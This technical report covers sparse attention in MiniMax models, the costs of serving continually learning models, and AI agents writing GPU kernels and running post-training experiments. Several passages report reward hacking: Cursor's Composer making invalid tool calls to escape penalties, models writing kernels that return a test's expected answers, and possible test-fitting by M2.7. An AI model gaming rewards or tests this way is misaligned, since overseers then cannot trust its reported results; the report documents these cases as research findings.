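Lai and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active per token, on 3 trillion tokens of text, images and video. One used full attention throughout. Another used sparse attention from the end of the warmup. The third trained with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens and then switched to sparse attention.

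| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Switched to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The first two models had almost identical training errors throughout. The switched model then trained on another 140 billion tokens of long texts and scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. It scored about 2 points lower than full attention on a test of ranking and using retrieved documents. Conversion had failed with sliding windows but worked here, probably because the index can still reach any part of the text. In a smaller trial, a sliding window with the same token budget predicted the text of agent tasks less accurately than sparse attention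 did.

MiniMax's history is a reason to be cautious about these results. The hybrid's weaknesses had appeared at larger scale and in RL, and M3 has about four times as many active parameters as this test model. For agent tasks, Lai and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted the text, and they left RL for later work.

### Two sets of speedups

Lai and colleagues report that sparse attention made prefill 14.2 times as fast and decode 7.6 times as fast at a million tokens. M3's model card gives 9 and 15 times, which VentureBeat reported before the launch as 9.7 and 15.6. The paper's figures differ from the model card's because Lai and colleagues compared sparse attention with full attention that had the same heads, while the model card compares M3 with M2, which has 48 query heads and 8 key-value heads.

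If the heads in both models are the same size, the head counts account for most of the gap. Prefill arithmetic grows with the number of query heads, and M2 has three-quarters as many as M3, so 14.2 becomes about 10.7. Decode depends mainly on how many keys and values the chip must read, and M2 has twice as many key-value heads, so 7.6 becomes about 15.2. These are rough estimates for one sparse layer, and M3's first three layers use full attention. For decode, the lower figures better measure the new attention, because the higher ones include the benefit of having fewer key-value heads.

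### What vLLM still had to write

M3 stores ordinary keys and values for every token, so vLLM could keep its existing scheduler and its way of dividing the KV cache into blocks. Its engineers set the cache blocks to 128 tokens to match M3's and added a second cache for the index keys. They still needed new kernels for release day:

| Kernel | Job |
|---|---|
| Prefill scoring | Scores the blocks for a whole prompt and selects the best |
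| Prefill sparse attention | Runs attention over the selected blocks; MiniMax supplied one version |
| Decode scoring | Scores blocks for each new token, in batches of texts with different lengths |
| Decode selection | Merges partial results and keeps the best blocks |
| Decode sparse attention | Runs attention over the selected blocks for each new token |
| Combined cache write | Normalizes the queries and keys, adds position signals and writes to the cache in one step |

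The decode kernels also had to handle several draft tokens per request, because the older fallback of using prefill kernels is slow on small batches. All of this worked at release, and so did short GRPO runs with vLLM generating the answers. 8-bit cache storage and wider support for running prefill and decode on separate GPUs were still on the roadmap, and long RL runs were still being checked.

### M4, Kimi K3 and the limits of the case

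SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3* dates M3 to June 1, 2026, seven months after M2. MiniMax kept releasing stronger full-attention models in the meantime, but they could not handle texts as long as M1 could. The maximum length dropped from a million tokens in M1 to 192,000 in M2 and returned to a million only with M3. M3 was also larger than M2 and was trained on images and video, so the new attention may not have taken all seven months to develop.

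MiniMax succeeded with the design closest to ordinary attention. Sparse attention keeps a separate entry for each token, which avoids the problems that a running table causes for prefix caching and speculative decoding, but those entries take up a lot of memory. Based on M3's configuration, its cache grows by about 123 KB per token at 16 bits per number, or roughly 123 GB for a million tokens, compared with about 27 KB per token for Moonshot's hybrid Kimi K3. MiniMax says memory capacity is a primary constraint on its work. For M4, it cut the cache per token to a quarter and moved most of the cache to solid-state drives, fetching blocks before the model needs them.

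M4 also addresses one doubt about sparse attention, because MiniMax used the equivalent of 20 percent of its pretraining compute for RL. According to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), M4 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, up from 19 for M3. M4 is also far larger than M3, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the change in attention.

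Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has recurrent layers, also scored 47, so MiniMax's bad experience with Lightning Attention doesn't show that recurrent designs fail at scale. MiniMax gives no scores for the hybrid's multi-hop weakness, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was the Lightning layer, the small number of full-attention layers or the training. Gated DeltaNet, the basis of Kimi's recurrent layers, can replace what it has stored under a key, while basic linear attention can only add to what it has stored.

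The change MiniMax finally kept was small. It adds two matrices to each attention layer and leaves the data, the tokenizer and next-token prediction as they were. Even so, it required a new training procedure, new kernels and a test run of 3 trillion tokens. A design that changed more would probably need more work, but one company's switch between forms of attention can't show how much more.

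## What would serving a model that keeps learning require?

MiniMax changed its attention layers twice, but the weights of each released model stayed fixed while people used it. A model that kept learning from its users would have to be served differently, because fixed weights are a main reason one chatbot can serve millions of people cheaply.

### Why fixed weights are cheap to serve

In an ordinary service, all users share one set of weights. At each step, the engine reads the weights from memory once and uses them to produce a token for every request in the batch. Any machine can handle any request, because every machine has the same weights and the application resends the conversation each time. Each conversation has its own KV cache, but if a machine fails, another can recompute the cache from the text.

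If each user's weights changed with use, the engine couldn't simply batch different users' requests together, because their weights would need different multiplications. The service would have to send each request to a machine that holds that user's weights, or send the weights to the machine. Prefix caching would also be much less useful. Keys and values depend on the weights that produced them, so users couldn't share a cache of a chatbot's standing instructions, and each update would make a user's own cache out of date. If a machine failed before saving what the model had learned, the service would have to repeat the training.

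### Memory for 1,000 users

The cost of serving depends on how much of the model changes. Suppose the model is 100 GB and runs on servers with eight 96 GB GPUs each, 768 GB in total. Each GPU costs $2 per hour, and a server can load a user's data at 50 GB per second. The service keeps all 1,000 users' data on the GPUs. The table leaves out KV caches. When users share a base model, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the total memory as S + N · a, where S is the size of the base model, N is the number of users and a is the size of each user's part.

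| What each user has | Size per user | Total memory | Servers | Cost per user per hour | Time to load one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full private copy | 100 GB | 100,000 GB | 143 | $2.29 | 2 seconds |
| Small adapter on a shared model | 100 MB | 200 GB | 1 | $0.016 | 2 milliseconds |
| Recurrent state only | 50 MB | 150 GB | 1 | $0.016 | 1 millisecond |

The 50 MB is close to the size of Kimi K3's recurrent state. A 100 MB adapter is also small by current standards, since K3's attention cache reaches that size after about 3,700 tokens.

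A service could save memory by loading only the active users' copies of the model. If 1 in 20 users were active at a time, their 50 private copies would fit on eight servers. But those copies would still be slow to run. If each GPU reads 4 TB per second and the model uses all its weights for every token, a server can read a 100 GB copy 320 times per second, so it can produce at most 320 tokens per second across all its users. With shared weights and 100 requests in a batch, the same reads could produce 32,000 tokens. Adapters keep most of this advantage, because the server would read only 10 GB of adapters per step on top of the 100 GB base.

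### Many adapters on one base model

The usual small adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input x produces

y = xW + xAB.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and A and B have an inner dimension (the rank) of 64, the adapter has about 3 percent as many numbers as W. The engine computes xW for the whole batch together and xAB separately for each user.

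Real adapters can be much larger than 100 MB. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists adapter sizes at rank 64: 0.21 GB for Llama3 8B, 1.69 GB for Mixtral 8x7B (a 94 GB model), and 6.18 GB for Qwen3-30B-A3B (a 60 GB model). The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which need larger adapters because each expert gets its own small matrices. With Mixtral, the 1,000 users in the example above would need three servers instead of one.

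Delays grow quickly when the adapters don't all fit in GPU memory. Chen and colleagues served 256 Mixtral adapters on eight GPUs and aimed to start 95 percent of answers within 0.25 seconds. When only a small share of the adapters fitted, the slowest 5 percent of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds, because each had to wait for another user's adapter to leave memory. To reduce these delays, they put the adapters on separate GPUs that several copies of the base model share. The main engine sends intermediate values to those GPUs and continues working while it waits. On average, this system handled 3.05 times as many requests within the time limits. The models had random weights, so the tests measured only speed.

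Smaller adapters also help. *Scute* (2026) tests types that take up only a few megabytes per customer, and one RTX A6000 workstation GPU could hold the adapters of all 1,024 customers. When both engines had to load adapters on demand, Scute generated 932 tokens per second, compared with 464 for an unmodified engine.

Standard serving software can now handle adapters. LMSYS (2026) reports that SGLang could serve many adapters at once on Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, on the day of the model's release. But these engines are built for adapters that don't change while the model writes. They can serve what a model learned earlier, but they aren't enough for a model that updates itself during a conversation.

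### Updating weights during a conversation

In test-time training, the model treats the text it reads as training data. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start with a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the system updates some of the weights:

W_new = W_old − η · (average gradient of the next-token error over those 1,000 tokens),

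where η is the learning rate. Earlier text therefore survives only in the changed weights. Pretraining prepares the model for this by minimizing the error it makes after such updates, which requires gradients of gradients.

With 3 billion parameters, this model predicted text better than one with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast. Serving it required no custom kernels, because the weights that change are in ordinary layers. But training it on short texts took 3.4 times as long as training a full-attention model, partly because the standard fast attention kernel can't compute gradients of gradients.

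The speed test processed one 128,000-token text at a time, so it does not measure the resources needed to serve many users with different weights. Memory would be a large part of those resources. In the 760-million-parameter version, about 12 percent of the parameters (88 million) change. If the share were the same in the 100 GB example, each user would need 11.6 GB, and 1,000 users would need 18 servers.

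*RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to batching when eight users share one GPU running a model that keeps learning. The model was a version of Qwen3-4B that updates some of its weights after every 128 tokens, using a method from *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026). The method updates only the last matrix in each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that follows attention, and freezes the block's other matrices.

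| Way of serving eight users | Tokens per second, all users together |
|---|---|
| One user at a time | 29.5 |
| Three separate copies of the model | 79.8 |
| Batching reads and updates separately | 274.6 |

The fastest method labels each user's next step as a read, which uses the weights, or a write, which changes them. The scheduler batches reads and writes separately and gives each user's weights a version number. An update becomes visible only to its own user, and only after it succeeds. Test scores on long documents were almost the same as when the model served one user at a time.

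Only 32 of the 4,096 steps in the main test were updates. When Yang and colleagues made updates much more frequent, their batching prototype's throughput fell to about 175 tokens per second, still six times the rate of serving one user at a time. Memory was the harder limit. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, seven users filled 65.6 GiB, although the model's weights take only about 8 GB, and an eighth user did not fit on the GPU.

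Training on a token also takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reduces the total by having the model mark the relevant passages and training only on those. The method was still slower than ordinary inference on shorter texts.

### Memory that learns without changing the whole network

A recurrent layer can be seen as a very small learner. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) describes each update of a recurrent state as one step of training, and the state works in much the same way in Titans and ATLAS, two other recurrent designs. Engines already store, copy and restore such states for K3 and similar hybrids, so a developer could keep a user's state between conversations with little new software.

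The drawback is that the state preserves few exact details. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text. A model with full attention found it 99 percent of the time, a recurrent model with Gated DeltaNet 7 percent, and their own model 6 percent. The latter two could attend directly only to the last 8,000 tokens, about 6 percent of the text, and apparently found the key only when it fell in that window. The recurrent state and the updated weights had captured the general content but not the detail.

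*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) stores facts separately from skills. The base model has a large table, and a hash of the last few tokens determines which rows the model reads. To store a fact, the system changes only the rows that the fact's trigger phrase points to. These changes take about 88 KB per user, or about 88 MB for 1,000 users, which is less than one adapter in the example. One adapter shared by all users teaches the model to reason about the stored facts.

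In one test, Li stored facts about 20 invented users in a model with 1.22 billion parameters. Using a separate LoRA for each user more than tripled the model's average error on unrelated text, while the table left it almost unchanged. On four larger models already tuned to follow instructions, LoRA adapters did less visible damage, and at most 20 percent of users got worse results on indirect questions, so the first test exaggerates the problem for strong models. The table also works only in a model pretrained with it, and it recognizes facts by their wording, so it stores facts but is not a general way to learn.

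### Updating one shared model every few hours

A service can avoid private weights by merging what it learns from everybody into one model. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, does this with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and releases the new version if its test scores hold up. In a comparison among users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

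All users still share the same fixed weights between updates, so the usual batching works. But real use is a less controlled training environment than a simulation. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so its Composer model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then had to count those calls as failures.

*When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) applies the same idea to a safer part of the system. It uses live requests to train the small draft model in speculative decoding, and replaces that model's weights without stopping the service. A bad update mostly reduces speed, because the large model still checks every token.

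Merging does not give each user a personal model. Li notes that two users' LoRA adapters interfere when combined, so a service can't simply combine what it has learned separately from thousands of users.

### The parts with no ready equivalent

Individual learners are harder to manage than to store. A 100 MB adapter for each of a million users takes 100 TB, and keeping 30 daily versions takes 3 PB. Yang and colleagues can undo a failed update within one conversation, but a service might discover in June that a user's model learned something wrong in March. It would then have to restore the March version and repeat the training since then without the bad material, which requires keeping the text as well as the weights. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) lists storing, loading, updating and removing millions of such states as a question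 for future research.

Replacing the base model causes a similar problem, because an adapter fits the exact weights it was trained on. The service would have to retrain its users' adapters for every new base model. Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released a week apart in September. A service would have to decide whether each improvement was worth retraining every adapter.

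Keeping users' data separate is also harder. Even with fixed weights, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that caches shared between customers can leak prompts. With private weights, a scheduler mistake could apply one person's memories to another's request. In Li's table, the address depends only on the words, so two users who stored facts under the same phrase would use the same rows, and the server has to swap in the right user's rows for each request. If a service merges users' data into shared weights, the model might repeat one user's private text to another, and the service has no simple way to remove that text, whereas it could delete a private adapter.

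*DeltaServe* (2026) partly solves the scheduling problem. It adds training to an existing inference engine by putting training examples in the same batch as users' requests, and it predicts from measured running times how much training the engine can fit in. It needs only an engine that can already batch several adapters. But it reserves one adapter for training, whereas a service with a separate learner for each user would have to train thousands and decide which to train first.

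Forgetting is a research problem as much as a software problem. Tandon and colleagues add a frozen layer beside each changing one to protect what the model learned in pretraining, but this does not protect what the user taught it last month. Checking for lost abilities also takes much more testing when each user has private weights. Cursor can test each new version once for everyone, but a service with a million such users would have a million versions to test, for safety as well as ability.

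### Can outside memory and frequent new models do the same job?

Most of these problems disappear if the weights stay fixed and the system stores what it learns as text. According to Li, the dominant methods in deployed products are memory files, which the application adds to the prompt, and retrieval, which looks up relevant notes for each question. A text file works with any future model, and a user can read, correct or delete it. Text also suits exact facts, which test-time training handled worst.

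Companies can improve agents in the same way. SiliconANGLE's *Relai raises $6.9M to enable verifiable and continuous learning for AI agents* (2026) describes a startup that changes agents' prompts, workflows, tools and stored context in response to their failures. Frequent model releases cover much of what remains, since models don't need to learn general knowledge and skills from each user's sessions.

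The case for changing weights rests mainly on skills and long histories. Text in the prompt takes up context and compute every time the model reads it, and a person's tacit way of working may be hard to write down. Li found that retrieval did worse than the learned table once the collection had more than about 100 facts, even with a model 2.5 times as large, though these were small models. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, an AI company, expects context to handle short-term learning and weight changes to work better over longer periods, according to a summary by ZenML. He is unsure whether the combination will be enough or whether continual learning needs new ideas.

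The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) ties the value of a private learner to how much a user does. Over a long session, a coding agent's own learned state might be worth its cost, while a shared model answers a single question just as well. This seems a sensible guide to where private learners would appear first, and it means a new architecture would not need to provide one for every user from the start.

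### Who is working on continual learning

Several startups want to go beyond outside memory. Fortune (2026) named three in February. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, co-founded Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million to build models that adapt as people use them. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to start Core Automation, and David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. Sacra's *Pathway* describes a fourth company that is developing a replacement for the transformer with continual learning as a goal and raised $30 million in August 2026.

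Trajectory is closer to existing products. Chowdhry (2026) says in *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning* that Trajectory's platform will let companies keep training agents on users' corrections, retries and edits. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Trajectory divides the work into recording what agents do, testing them, improving the software around the model, and improving the model itself. Only the last requires new weights.

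The products companies have shipped so far keep weights fixed between updates. Cursor updates both Composer and the model behind its Tab code suggestions. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Thinking Machines sells a training service, Tinker, and lists continual learning among its uses. Customers can use Tinker to train their own models repeatedly, but the models don't learn while they answer.

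## How far can today's engineers and AI coding agents shorten the rebuild?

A rebuild also needs experienced engineers, who build most of the other inputs. Much of what they know has little to do with transformers, so it would still help with a new architecture. AI agents now also write a large share of the code, but they are much better at some parts of the rebuild than at others.

### What engineers know that isn't specific to transformers

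Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a transformer it finished training in early 2022. Over two months on 992 GPUs, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers replaced more than 100 machines. The training error also jumped several times, and each time the engineers returned to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and continued.

By 2024 Meta was training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. In one 54-day stretch the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, but engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, because software handled the other failures. That software would help with any architecture, since a faulty GPU stops a recurrent model as well as a transformer. But choosing a safe learning rate after a jump in the error depends much more on experience with the particular architecture.

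| Skill | Example | With a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Running large clusters | Finding faulty GPUs and restarting from a saved copy | Carries over |
| Data work | Removing copies, filtering and checking licenses | Carries over for any model that learns from text |
| Designing experiments | Comparing models of equal size and measuring the noise between runs | Carries over, if small runs still predict large ones |
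| Debugging | Tracing a bad score to the data, the code or rounding | Carries over, but the likely causes change |
| Writing kernels | Fitting an operation to a GPU's memory | Knowledge of the GPU carries over, but engineers have to rebuild the kernels for new operations |
| Judging settings by experience | Guessing a good learning rate or initialization | Re-tune for replaced layers, rebuild for a new way of learning |

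Good judgment about settings can save a lot of compute. Yi Tay, who had left Google to co-found the startup Reka, wrote in a 2024 essay that a small company couldn't afford systematic tests. Reka's team changed many settings at once, relied on instinct, and needed only a few short test runs to find the recipe for a model with 21 billion parameters. That instinct would be less reliable with an unfamiliar architecture, as Ai2 found when it post-trained its first hybrid model.

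### How quickly new laboratories caught up

Three laboratories founded in 2023 show how long a capable team needs to get close to the best models of its time.

| Laboratory | Founded | What it brought | First model close to the leaders | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | Researchers who had worked on Meta's Llama and DeepMind's Chinchilla | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months |
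| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Staff and about 10,000 GPUs from the hedge fund High-Flyer | R1, January 2025 | 18 months |
| xAI | July 2023 (public launch) | Researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | Grok 3, February 2025 | 19 months |

All three trained transformers and could read years of published recipes, so their 10 to 19 months do not include searching for a way to train an unfamiliar design. Part of that time went to hiring people and obtaining GPUs, which an established company would not have to repeat.

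Moonshot's record is a closer match for replacing a layer. Its *Kimi Linear* paper introduced K3's recurrent layer in October 2025, in a 48-billion-parameter model, and K3 followed nine months later. Moonshot already had a strong team, a cluster and a working data pipeline, and it had adapted an existing layer. Nine months is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a well-equipped company would need after testing a new layer at medium scale. David Silver and Jerry Tworek have started laboratories to change how models learn, but these are too new to have a comparable record.

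### Agents that write kernels

A new layer usually starts as a short, slow program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Turning it into a fast kernel used to take specialists. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this on 26 operations for which experts had already written fast kernels. Each agent received a description, the slow PyTorch version and up to 350 turns to write, run, time and revise a kernel on NVIDIA's B200 chip. In a second round, it also received an explanation of the experts' design, but not their code.

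A score of 1 means matching the speed of the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for a task. Tasks without a valid kernel score 0.5.

| Kernels by | Correct, without explanation | Speed score | Correct, with explanation | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 of 26 | 2.68 | 26 of 26 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 26 | 1.38 | 26 of 26 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 of 26 | 1.31 | 26 of 26 | 2.01 |
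| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 26 | 1.18 | 25 of 26 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 of 26 | 1.16 | 25 of 26 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | – | 2.33 | – | – |
| PyTorch reference | – | 0.056 | – | – |

The experts' kernels were about 42 times as fast as the PyTorch versions (2.33 / 0.056), so a new layer without kernel work could look hopelessly slow. GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without being given an explanation, and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched them after it was given one.

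One such explanation is for a task from the Muon optimizer. The optimizer repeatedly updates a wide matrix X by multiplying it by a small square matrix P, so that X₁ = P₀X₀, X₂ = P₁X₁ and so on for five steps. The PyTorch version rewrites the wide matrix, which has 4,096 × 11,008 numbers, at every step. The experts combine several of the small matrices first and apply the result to the wide matrix only twice. Li and colleagues supplied the explanations in three parts, covering the algorithm, the movement of data and low-level GPU tricks. For the three strongest models, the algorithm part brought the largest average gain. The inventors of a new layer could often write that part themselves, even if they aren't kernel specialists.

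Earlier agents depended more on people. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's entry in a contest to beat the kernels in FlashInfer, an open-source library. Engineers chose reference code, switched between GPT-5 and Claude models when progress stalled, and decided which kernels to keep. The team also ran agents without this guidance. The table gives speedups over FlashInfer, so a value below 1 means the new kernel was slower.

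| Operation | Agents guided by engineers | Agents alone | Test rounds for the agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68 | 14.54 | 29 |
| Choosing which tokens sparse attention reads | 18.05 | 3.81 | 20 |
| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 13.70 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 1.62 | 0.27 | 40 |
| Gated DeltaNet, writing tokens | 1.12 | 0.83 | 10 |

The guided agents won every time, but the other agents had only 10 rounds on each Gated DeltaNet task and used a different search program. The gap in the table is therefore larger than the engineers' contribution. Another team in the same contest did much better on the mixture-of-experts layer. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.71 for its generated kernel, just above the 1.68 of the best entry in the track for agents with human help.

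Agents have also sped up kernels in bulk. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes work by Cursor and NVIDIA in which agents improved 235 kernels in three weeks. According to PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, an open system produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks in KernelBench, a standard test.

Some of these gains shrink in real use, because a kernel may be fast for the few input sizes in a test and slow for others. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes ordinary attention kernels that agents wrote for two generations of NVIDIA chips. On average, these were only 1.10 and 1.07 times as fast as the fastest existing kernel for each input size. *LLM4LLM* (2026) warns that unconstrained models sometimes cheat by writing kernels that return the test's expected answers.

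### Moving code between chips and engines

Even a well-optimized kernel may need rewriting for a new chip. NVIDIA's B200, for example, has a separate memory for the results of matrix multiplication, which the older H100 lacks. In *CAKE*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite a large mixture-of-experts kernel from the older generation to run on the B200. The new kernel used 15 to 18 percent less GPU time than NVIDIA's own version of the operation.

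Their agents write in a language that states which groups of GPU threads do which job and which memory they share. A compiler can then identify a specific error before the kernel runs, rather than the agent seeing only a crash. In a test on another operation, three runs with this language reached a median of 1.144 times the speed of a tuned kernel after 80 million tokens. Three runs in NVIDIA's ordinary programming languages reached 0.928 times and took about twice as long. Agents also rebuilt 11 well-known kernels with access to the originals. Ten matched or beat the original's speed, and the other reached 96.5 percent of it.

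The tools support only NVIDIA chips. To use them on another maker's chips, engineers would have to rebuild the part that translates the language into machine instructions. Ye and colleagues have not measured how much work that would take.

Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe*, had agents write a complete inference engine for one model, one chip and one kind of use. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, which vLLM and SGLang engineers had optimized heavily, the agents' engine was about as fast as theirs. For less common combinations, the agents' engines were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast. This suggests that agents would help a new architecture most where the general engines are weakest, though the comparison is uneven because a specialized engine doesn't have to support anything else.

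Agents did worse at adjusting an existing engine. In *InferenceBench* (2026), the top-ranked agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 8.08 on a combined measure of speed, compared with 4.05 for vLLM's default settings. A conventional automatic tuner scored 11.53, and the best result of a random search scored 10.20. A simple program can be the better choice when a task consists of trying many combinations of known settings.

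Coding agents can also stop before finishing a long task. This happened often in *EngineAgent* (2026), which covers adding models to engines for phones and similar devices, so the researchers added a trigger that restarted the agents until the tests passed or five hours ran out.

Agents already help maintain the public engines. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) lists written instructions that agents follow when they add new diffusion models to SGLang, measure their speed and check compressed versions. People still have to keep the whole engine working. Luu's *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (2026) reports that vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures and merged 1,918 code changes in June 2026, or about 64 a day.

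### Why ports are easier to check than recipes

A port suits an agent because a correct version already exists. The agent can run the slow and fast versions on the same inputs, compare their outputs and time them, without needing a person to check the result. Hobbyists who rebuilt the source code of commercial video games in 2026 had the same advantage, because they could automatically check the rebuilt code against the original game (TechSpot, *Decompilation on Steroids*, October 2026).

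The check catches only the errors that its inputs trigger. In the FlashInfer contest, one of Baidu's kernels passed the team's test on three random inputs per case, but more extensive testing later exposed rare errors. A good test of a recurrent kernel must also include long texts, because errors build up in the layer's state.

Nothing plays the role of the correct version when a team looks for a stable training recipe. The only way to judge a recipe is to train a model with it and measure the result. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, give the delay for one attempt as

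feedback delay = time to prepare the data and train + time to evaluate the model.

Each of Ai2's early tests of recurrent layers would take roughly 400 GPU-hours, or about two days on eight GPUs. If a kernel test takes one minute, an agent could try about 3,000 kernels in that time. Training results are also noisier than kernel test results, and a training recipe that works at 1 billion parameters may fail at 50 billion, as Jamba's did.

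### Agents that run post-training experiments

Agents have improved quickly at post-training, where runs are shorter than in pretraining. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) gave agents ten hours and one GPU to improve a base model. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent on the tests, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained.

By October a team of AI agents had matched the developers of one small model at post-training it. Zhou and colleagues gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and asked them to post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, a transformer with 4 billion parameters. The agents could use public data and starter code for the usual methods, but could not use a stronger model as a teacher. People kept the machines running but gave no research advice. The work took 104 hours and cost about $12,000.

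| Model | Six tests the agents could use | Six tests the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's post-trained version | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents had about 3,300 GPU-hours of compute, compared with 10 in *PostTrainBench*, so better agents explain only part of the improvement. They also used known methods. They fine-tuned on public examples of worked reasoning, applied RL, averaged the weights of one another's models and trained models on their own answers. Much of the public data had come from stronger models.

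Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same collection of reasoning examples, and they dropped the few alternatives they tried later. They checked the format, length and difficulty of their data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in 1,338 runs by earlier agents on *PostTrainBench*. From one training experiment to the next in the same run, the agents changed strategy, meaning the training method, the source of the data or the order of stages, in 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1 percent). Otherwise they adjusted details such as the learning rate. Whatever the task, Claude Code usually began by training all of a model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small adapter.

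Giving the agent more information didn't make it change strategy. Lim and colleagues had a second agent review Claude Code's models and suggest improvements. Claude Code adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. When a person told it once, halfway through, to switch strategy, its final score was up to 17.44 points higher than when it continued alone for the same remaining time. The controlled experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, so newer agents may switch strategy more readily, but Zhou and colleagues' agents also settled on one approach early.

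The habit of only refining a first idea would matter more with a new architecture. For a 4-billion-parameter transformer, an agent's first strategy is usually a good one, because researchers have published so much about similar models. Hybrids sometimes need a different teacher or a second round of fine-tuning, and diffusion models need a different form of RL, so an agent with this habit could use its whole budget on the wrong strategy. An experienced researcher who looks in every day or two could prevent much of that.

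### What MiniMax reports about M2.7

MiniMax has used its own model in its RL work, and its announcement of M2.7 describes a typical experiment. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data and starts the run. During the run, the agent reads logs, looks into odd measurements, fixes code and runs quick tests. Researchers step in for the important decisions. The company says M2.7 can handle 30 to 50 percent of this workflow, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the same range as a share of the team's "daily iteration workload".

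Neither account explains how MiniMax measured the share. It could refer to hours of work, steps in the process or lines of code, and each would mean something different for the schedule. MiniMax also doesn't report how often researchers had to redo the agent's work, or whether experiments finished sooner. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language models, similarly treats the figures as internal measurements that outsiders can't reproduce.

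In a second example, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving the software that a coding agent runs in. It added a check for repeated actions, searched for better sampling settings and raised performance on MiniMax's internal tests by 30 percent. M2.7 kept or reversed each change based on test results. MiniMax doesn't mention any tests that M2.7 never used, so some of the gain may come from fitting the tests.

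The workflow is plausible, since it consists mostly of tasks with quick feedback, such as reading logs and repairing code. But the company already had a working recipe for a full-attention model, so this is little evidence of how much M2.7 would have helped with an unfamiliar architecture.

### Do agents know transformer code best?

Agents learn to program from existing code, and most recent code for language models concerns attention. Agent-based tools for writing kernels also mostly target language models in PyTorch, as Brodsky, Kashmira and Mars (2026) note in *Kernel Forge*. An agent might therefore do well on a new attention kernel but badly on an operation it has rarely seen.

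The best test so far uses Kimi Delta Attention. Ye and colleagues gave agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol the mathematics and a way to check answers, but withheld Moonshot's fast kernel, using it only for timing comparisons. The agents' kernel for processing prompts was 2.05 times as fast as Moonshot's across six input sizes, and it worked when SGLang served the full Kimi K3 model. For generating tokens, the agents' kernels were 1.14 times as fast as FlashInfer's across 30 input sizes. These results are good evidence that agents can write fast kernels for a recurrent layer. However, the layer is a variant of Gated DeltaNet, which researchers had published well before, so the model may have seen related code in training.

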